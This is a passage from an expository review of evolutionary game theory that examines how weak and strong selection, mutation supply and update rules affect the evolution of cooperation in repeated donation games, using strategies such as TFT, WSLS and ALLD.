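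In the middle range, the favoured rule resembles anti-TFT but cooperates much less. Two players who both use it cooperate occasionally, which brings them some of the benefit of mutual help. If a defector begins to cooperate after a defection with a small probability β, cooperation with its own kind rises by β. Across all opponents, it gives away β/2 and gets back only β/12. The net change in L is positive if

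(1 − c) > 5(1 + c)/12,

that is, if c is below 7/17, or about 0.41. This agrees with the limit of 2/5 that Baek and colleagues found numerically.

If players can also respond to their own last move, a variant of WSLS leads when c is below about 0.45. It cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects when the two moves differed, and cooperates after mutual defection only with some probability. It is less exploitable by ALLD than pure WSLS is, but takes longer to recover from a mistake.

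At somewhat higher costs of cooperation, weak selection most favours a rule that cooperates only if it cooperated in the last round and its partner defected. A lone ALLD player could exploit players who follow this rule, earning 1/3 per round while they earn (1 − c)/4. But a mutant drawn at random from the continuum almost never plays exactly ALLD. Nearly all mutants have some chance of cooperating in every situation, and against them the rule behaves like ALLD. Baek and colleagues conclude that one can't judge a strategy's resistance to invasion without knowing which invaders mutation is likely to produce.

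In larger populations, GTFT can also remain common at benefits too low to favour WSLS. Imhof and colleagues calculated the abundances of ALLC, ALLD, TFT, WSLS and one version of GTFT in a population of 10,000 players with c = 1 and b = 1.5. GTFT's abundance was 63 per cent if it forgave one defection in ten, but ALLD's was 95 per cent if GTFT forgave one in three. At b = 2.5, the abundance of WSLS was more than 90 per cent in both cases.

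### Which strategies mutation supplies

Whether weak selection can favour ALLC depends on anti-TFT, a strategy few people would expect to meet. Anti-TFT has this influence because mutants are assumed to be as likely to use it as any other strategy. The result changes if anti-TFT arises less often than ALLC, ALLD and TFT, which remain equally common among mutants. At c = 0.1, selection raises ALLC above its neutral share when mutation is rare if anti-TFT arises less than 38 per cent as often as each of the others. When mutation is frequent, the cutoff is 64 per cent. The condition for cooperation therefore depends on how often mutation produces each strategy, as well as on the payoffs.

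García and Traulsen (2025) argue that modellers should include every rule of the same complexity, since even a rare strategy can help a population move into or out of cooperation. In their simulations, including all rules that respond to the partner's last move had a modest but noticeable effect, and using only the usual three strategies overestimated cooperation. This is a good reason to test a result against the full set, but we can't learn from a complete list of rules how often people try each one. Treating all rules as equally likely to be tried is a further assumption, and it matters most under weak selection, when payoffs do little to remove unsuccessful rules.

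A biased supply of mutants can reverse which of two strategies is more abundant. García and Traulsen showed in 2012 that for any finite intensity of selection, a sufficiently large difference between the two mutation rates outweighs any disadvantage in the game. Under weak selection the difference can be small. In the earlier example with Nδ = 0.06, defectors had an abundance of 0.515 and cooperators 0.485. If defectors turned into cooperators seven per cent more often than the reverse, cooperators would be more abundant.

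Restricting which strategies can mutate into which others does not always matter, however. If a mutation can change only one reaction at a time in the set of four reactive rules, ALLC and ALLD can turn into TFT or anti-TFT but not into each other. Balancing the takeovers between the uniform populations, as in the compassion model, gives the same abundances as uniform mutation when mutation is rare and selection weak. ALLC no longer competes directly with ALLD, but it loses to anti-TFT, and both TFT and anti-TFT lose to ALLD, which leaves ALLC as far behind as under uniform mutation. García and Traulsen found a large effect in their eight-strategy game, but with a different set of strategies and stronger selection.

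In *The evolvability of cooperation under local and non-local mutations*, Stewart and Plotkin studied strategies that remember both players' last moves. They found that restricting mutants to strategies similar to their parents' made mutual cooperation harder to evolve and widened the range of outcomes that could resist invasion.

In simulations with strong selection, Baek and colleagues made most mutants' probabilities of cooperating fall close to 0 or 1 instead of spreading them evenly. This increased cooperation only slightly when players made errors in one move in a hundred, but much more when they made errors in one move in ten thousand, especially at intermediate costs. Successful players nearly always continued mutual cooperation and rarely cooperated in any other situation, so defectors could hardly exploit them. More cooperative mutants could still replace them, but these mutants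 had only a small advantage and could take a long time to succeed.

Tkadlec and colleagues found that rare mutation led to almost permanent defection in a large population with ALLC, ALLD and GTFT. When they replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. Their selection was not weak, but the weak-selection condition gives the same contrast. At c = 0.7, with GTFT forgiving one defection in ten, ALLD leads when ALLC is present, and GTFT leads when a second copy of ALLD replaces ALLC. Supplying fewer unconditional cooperators thus produces more cooperation, because defectors can exploit ALLC players.

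## What changes when selection is not weak

When Nδ is not small, payoffs can move abundances far from 1/n, and the sign of L + μH may not correctly indicate whether a strategy's abundance is above or below 1/n.

### Which limit comes first

The one-third law assumes both a large population and weak selection. *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* (Sample and Allen, 2016) works out what happens when δ goes to zero first and when N goes to infinity first. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) had named the two orders without formally defining them.

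The order in which the limits are taken matters even for a mutant whose fitness is always 0.1 per cent above everyone else's. If δ goes to zero first, its fixation probability is 1/N plus half the advantage. If N goes to infinity first, the probability equals the advantage, 0.001. With 100 players, the exact value is 0.0105, which matches the first formula and is about ten times the second. With 100,000 players, the exact value is 0.0010, which matches the second formula and is about twice the first.

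With a constant advantage, both orders at least agree that selection favours the mutant. In a game they may not. If N goes to infinity first, a single player of strategy 1 beats the neutral value of 1/N, apart from borderline cases, only if

a_12 > a_22 and a_11 + a_12 > a_21 + a_22.

The mutant must earn more than the residents while it is still alone, and it must be risk-dominant. Against ALLD, TFT easily meets the second requirement but fails the first, because it loses the first round to every defector. In the ten-round game with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the invasion barrier is 1/17, the fraction of the population above which TFT earns more than ALLD. Chance can carry TFT over this barrier in a finite population, but the barrier corresponds to more players as N grows.

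Selection can still favour TFT in endless games, through one of Sample and Allen's borderline cases. If payoffs are averaged per round, the first round no longer counts, so a_12 and a_22 both equal P. TFT is then favoured if a_11 exceeds a_21, which it does because R > P. Its fixation probability falls as the population grows, but only in proportion to 1/√N, so it stays above 1/N.

Between the two extremes one can let N grow while holding Nδ fixed, as Wang and Durrett (2018) do in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*. For the ten-round game, TFT's payoff lead at a share x is 17x − 1, and its fixation probability in this limit is 1/N divided by

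∫ exp(−Nδ(17x²/2 − x)) dx,

with x running from 0 to 1. The formula gives the following values.

| Nδ | TFT's chance of taking over from ALLD, relative to a neutral mutant |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.07 |

Stronger selection at first raises TFT's chance of fixation, because TFT's large gains above the barrier count for more. This chance peaks at an Nδ of about 12. After that, TFT's small disadvantage while rare becomes harder to overcome by luck, and at an Nδ of about 95 its chance of fixation falls below that of a neutral mutant. The one-third law therefore correctly predicts that selection favours TFT well beyond the range in which its formula is accurate, but the prediction is wrong once Nδ exceeds about 95.

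TFT's fixation probability exceeds ALLD's when a_11 + a_12 > a_21 + a_22, and this condition is the same in both orders. In this game TFT's probability is e^(7.5Nδ) times ALLD's. At Nδ = 200, TFT hardly ever takes over from ALLD, but ALLD takes over from TFT far more rarely. If these are the only two strategies and mutation is rare, the population spends nearly all its time at TFT in the long run, but may take extremely long to get there from ALLD.

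### How much depends on the update rule

Wu and colleagues found that many update rules agree to first order in δ. They also calculated the second-order term, which begins to matter as selection strengthens. This term also agrees across processes in which players compare payoffs in pairs and imitate. It depends on the imitation rule only through how steeply the chance of copying rises at equal payoffs, divided by that chance itself. Players who seldom copy anyone when payoffs are equal therefore respond to the game as if selection were stronger.

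Moran processes do not agree at second order, because the result can depend on the payoffs themselves, not only their differences. Suppose two players earn 3 and 1 and δ = 0.1. With fitness 1 + δπ, the first is 1.18 times as fit as the second. If both earn 10 more, the ratio falls to 1.10. With fitness e^(δπ), the ratio is 1.22 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that the second-order term for this exponential fitness matches the one for imitation.

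The common theory does not cover rules with zero slope at the point where payoffs have no effect, and the one-third law generally fails for them. The rule of always copying the better of two strategies has no weak-selection limit, because even a tiny payoff difference determines the direction of change.

People may also change strategy without looking at anyone else's payoff. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, studied players who compare their own payoff with an aspiration level and are more likely to switch if they fall short of it. In two-player games with two strategies, weak selection favours the same strategy as it does under imitation, whatever the aspiration level. In games with more players, aspiration and imitation can favour different strategies.

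Both results arise because, in a neutral population, dissatisfied players switch even when everyone uses the same strategy, which keeps the population near an equal mixture without any mutation. With two strategies and two players, this equal mixture gives the same answer as an average over all mixtures. With three or more strategies, the aspiration rule should behave like frequent mutation if players who switch pick a strategy at random. The sign of H should then decide which strategies the rule favours, and this would benefit unconditional cooperators.

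### Rankings that change as selection strengthens

In two-player games with two strategies, stronger selection never reverses the ranking of abundances under imitation. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, asked whether this also holds with more strategies. They generated random payoff tables, drawing each entry independently from either a normal distribution or a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each table, they calculated the abundances under imitation with rare mutation over a wide range of selection intensities, and counted how often two strategies swapped places in the ranking.

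About a quarter of the games with three strategies had at least one such swap. The proportion rose quickly with the number of strategies, and Wu, García and colleagues describe a change as almost certain with eight or more. They also proved that checking only zero and infinitely strong selection can miss a swap in between. For any smooth, strictly increasing imitation rule and any chosen intensity, if the population is large enough, there is a three-strategy game in which two strategies swap places at that intensity, even though all strategies are equally abundant at zero selection and in the limit of infinitely strong selection.

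According to the paper, the results change because weak selection adds up the sizes of all pairwise wins and losses, whereas under strong selection each takeover favours the risk-dominant strategy of the pair. The size of a win then matters less than which strategy wins.

Unlike random numbers, repeated-game payoffs contain many ties and repeated entries, so the figure of one quarter isn't necessarily how often such changes occur in games of reciprocity. But one can do the same calculation for ALLC, ALLD and TFT. The table below gives the results for the earlier donation game with ten rounds, b = 6 and c = 1, in a large population with rare mutation and pairwise imitation.

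| Nδ | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.357 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 300 | below 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 500 | below 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The ranking changes twice. ALLD overtakes ALLC when Nδ is about 0.25, which is unsurprising because b/c is only just above the weak-selection threshold for ALLC to rank above ALLD. ALLD then overtakes TFT when Nδ is about 350.

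The second change comes from how a population leaves each state. Under strong selection, a TFT population almost never loses to defectors directly. It drifts to ALLC, whose mutants take over with the neutral probability of 1/N, and defectors then quickly replace ALLC. An ALLD population is replaced only when a TFT mutant takes over. TFT is therefore more abundant than ALLD exactly when that mutant's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N. With only TFT and ALLD present, a TFT mutant just had to be more likely to take over than an ALLD mutant. With ALLC added, its chance must be compared with 1/N instead, and the result of that comparison depends on the order of limits.

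Stronger selection promotes cooperation over most of this table. The combined share of ALLC and TFT rises from 0.68 to 0.92 as Nδ grows from 0.01 to 10, and then falls to 0.19 at 500.

### Nowak's simulations of large populations

Martin Nowak's much richer simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* show a similar rise and fall. Players remember both moves of the last round, and a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome. Errors keep every probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999. In each generation, players play an endless game with each of a few random partners. Each player then compares payoffs with a random role model or, with probability u, tries a new strategy.

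Nowak counted a population as cooperative from when its cooperation rate rose above 90 per cent until it fell below 70 per cent. With b = 1 and c = 0.95, populations of 100 to 1,000 players were almost never cooperative by this definition at a selection intensity of 0.1. At an intensity of 100, a population of 1,000 was cooperative most of the time over a wide range of mutation rates.

Nowak calls a selection intensity of 0.1 weak, but multiplied by these population sizes it comes to between 10 and 100. Neutral drift can't explain the lack of cooperation, because mutation in this model supplies each strategy as often as its mirror image, in which cooperation and defection trade places. Without selection, the cooperative and defective states would therefore be equally common, and in the true weak-selection limit average cooperation would be close to one half. Selection here is strong enough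 to push the population towards defection, which agrees with the weak-selection results for memory-one strategies, where ALLD-like rules lead when the cost of cooperation is high.

In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation remained high up to a cost of c = 0.997 and collapsed between 0.997 and 0.998. By comparison, weak selection with rare mutation makes win-stay, lose-shift the most abundant of the sixteen deterministic rules only if c is below 0.46. As c approaches b, two cooperators gain almost nothing over two defectors, while the gain from exploiting a cooperator stays close to 1. Stronger selection multiplies both gains, so it can't change their ratio. Larger populations do help. At a selection intensity of 10 and c = 0.99, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500 and reached about 91 per cent in a population of 100,000.

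Nowak explains this by how long each state lasts. Defection can end only after mutation produces TFT-like strategies that can invade as a group. At a selection intensity of 10, spells of defection lasted around 100,000 generations when mutation was rare, but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of u = 0.005. More mutation therefore shortens defection at every population size he studied.

The effect of mutation on cooperation depends on population size. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift towards leniency until defectors can invade. With 100 players, mutation only shortened the cooperative spells. With 1,000, a moderate amount of mutation lengthened them to about 50,000 generations, roughly two and a half times as long as when mutation was rare. Nowak attributes this to a diverse community of strategies, which slows the drift towards ALLC. One likely reason is that a steady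 supply of uncooperative mutants lets TFT earn more than ALLC, when the two would otherwise earn the same.

Mutation has a different role here than in the buffer effect. In Nowak's model, cooperation can sustain itself once established, and mutation helps the population reach cooperation and avoid losing it to drift.

Selection can also be strong enough to hinder cooperation. With 1,000 players, the mutation rate needed for cooperation to prevail more than half the time rose from about 0.0001 at an intensity of 100 to 0.0008 at 1,000 and 0.006 at 10,000. With 100 players and an intensity of 10,000, the population was cooperative at most 15 per cent of the time. Strong selection makes both cooperative and defecting populations more stable, so more mutants must appear in a defecting population before one spreads. The same problem appeared in the table for ALLC, ALLD and TFT, where TFT's initial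 loss became decisive at high Nδ.

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak had already found in 2023 that mutation enhances cooperation in the repeated donation game. Every player in their simulations met every other, which limited them to 100 players for memory-one strategies and 200 for strategies that react only to the partner's last move. In further simulations with 100 players and deterministic two-round memory strategies, cooperation evolved at low costs, needed an intermediate mutation rate at moderate costs, and hardly evolved at high costs. Nowak's results agree for that population size, since at c = 0.95 his populations of 100 with two-round memory earned a median of 54 per cent of the maximum payoff, compared with 97 per cent for populations of 1,000.

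The result depends on which strategies mutation produces. In Nowak's standard set-up, each probability in a mutant's strategy has a one-in-three chance of taking its lowest value and the same chance of taking its highest. Spreading mutants evenly over all values made the process much less efficient. Restricting players to the sixteen deterministic memory-one rules failed to produce cooperation in most games. Large populations and strong selection are therefore not enough for cooperation.

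### Favoured, or merely not yet eliminated?

Other models show cooperation falling as selection strengthens. Mintz and Fu varied the intensity of selection for the four types in their compassion model, with rare mutation. In the game they plotted, the share of unconditional cooperators peaked slightly at an intermediate intensity, while the combined share of cooperators and friendly reciprocators only fell. This does not contradict the weak-selection result that selection always raises that combined share, because that result assumes reciprocators never change their default action, and in the plotted calculation they do.

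Two studies of cheap talk raise the question of what survival under weak selection means. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) let players signal an intention to cooperate before a one-shot donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. Unconditional and conditional cooperators both signal, but conditional cooperators cooperate only with others who signal. One type of defector stays silent and the other signals falsely. Song, Shen and Han conclude that cheap talk can't sustain cooperation in well-mixed populations unless selection is weak. At selection intensities up to about 0.01, each of the four strategies had a share of around 0.25. Under strong selection, the defectors took over.

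With four strategies, each has a share of 0.25 when there is no selection. A cooperator share of 0.25 therefore shows that selection has not yet removed the cooperators, but not that it favours them. The general condition gives the signs of small deviations from 0.25. With rare mutation and no cost for conditional reasoning, L is as follows.

| Strategy | L |
|---|---|
| unconditional cooperator | −0.20 |
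| conditional cooperator | 0.15 |
| silent defector | −0.15 |
| false signaller | 0.20 |

Selection favours conditional cooperators, who recognise silent defectors and refuse to help them, but it favours false signallers even more. The L values of the two cooperative strategies sum to −0.05, so weak selection slightly reduces cooperation in this game. The sum is positive only if b/c exceeds 7, and here it is 6. A cost for conditional reasoning doesn't change the sum, because it applies to one cooperative strategy and one defecting strategy.

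In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) extended the model to all eight deterministic strategies. They correctly attribute the equal shares at intensities below 0.01 to neutral transitions. They report that silent unconditional defection is the most abundant strategy throughout the parameter space in well-mixed populations. But on a lattice, where players interact only with neighbours, both models sustain cooperation under strong selection.

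### How strongly people respond to payoffs

Whether selection is weak among people who learn from each other is an empirical question. Wu and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the way people update their strategies has some features of weak selection, and Du and colleagues note that people may adjust their strategies only weakly in response to payoffs. In 2010 Arne Traulsen and colleagues had people play a simple game on a lattice. Players changed strategy spontaneously, as if by mutation, more often than many models assume.

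Imitation is difficult to measure because people can match a successful neighbour's action without copying it. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a 13 by 13 lattice, and more than 70 per cent of their actions agreed with the best-performing neighbour's. But there are only two actions, so if the best neighbour defects nine times in ten and a player who ignores neighbours defects three times in four, their actions still agree 70 per cent of the time. In the paper's simulations of players who always imitate the best neighbour, cooperation ended up either at zero or close to 100 per cent, never at the level observed in people.

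*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks* (2012) found about 75 per cent agreement with imitating the most successful action nearby, rising during the game. That action was almost always defection, so anyone who defected seemed to be imitating success. The study also fitted a rule that ignores payoffs, in which people respond to their own last move and the number of neighbours who cooperated.

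Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, say there had been little or no evidence that people copy more successful opponents in such games. For a cleaner test, they compared a treatment in which players could see payoff differences with one in which they could not. If people imitate success, they should switch between cooperation and defection differently in the two treatments.

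Such experiments provide evidence about δ, not Nδ. Payoffs can still matter even if people imitate their neighbours only weakly, since cooperation varied widely with the payoffs in the repeated games that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed.

### Is weak selection a good first approximation?

Strong selection often amplifies a tendency already present under weak selection, which is one argument for weak-selection analysis. In the simulations of *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020), all qualitative conclusions from the weak-selection analysis held as δ increased. If producers of a benefit had an average frequency above one half, stronger selection raised it further. Conclusions that assumed rare mutation were less robust than those that assumed weak selection. Du and colleagues also found that their weak-selection condition remained reliable at higher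 intensities. However, both studies looked at competition between two strategies, where rankings are much more stable than with three.

Random variation in payoffs makes weak selection more plausible. Nowak cites earlier work showing that the effective intensity of selection is lower when players meet a random number of partners, so that users of the same strategy earn different amounts. People usually judge a strategy from a few encounters, where much of the outcome is due to luck.

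Frequent exploration also helps, because roughly δ/u then has to be small, rather than Nδ. In the same game with b = 6 and c = 1, suppose there are 10,000 players, δ = 0.001 and one newcomer in ten tries a random strategy. Nδ is 10, far outside the usual range, but the formula gives 0.347 for TFT, only slightly above one third. If people explore as often as Traulsen's experiment suggests, the high-mutation conditions may apply to large populations where the low-mutation ones would not.

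The requirement that Nδ be small is severe when mutation is rare. Antal and colleagues used a selection strength of δ = 0.003 to simulate 30 players. To keep Nδ equally small with 1,000 players, δ would have to be 0.00009, so an extra unit of payoff would raise fitness by less than 0.01%.

The more serious objection is that the sign of a weak-selection result may change as selection strengthens. In the three-strategy game, ALLC was slightly more abundant than ALLD at first but lost that lead while Nδ was still well below 1. Wu, García and colleagues therefore recommend calculating abundances at intermediate intensities as well as in the limits. This is easy with few strategies and rare mutation, because each row of the three-strategy table above needs only six fixation probabilities. The weak-selection approximation is harder to avoid when many strategies are present at once, because the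 number of possible mixtures grows quickly.
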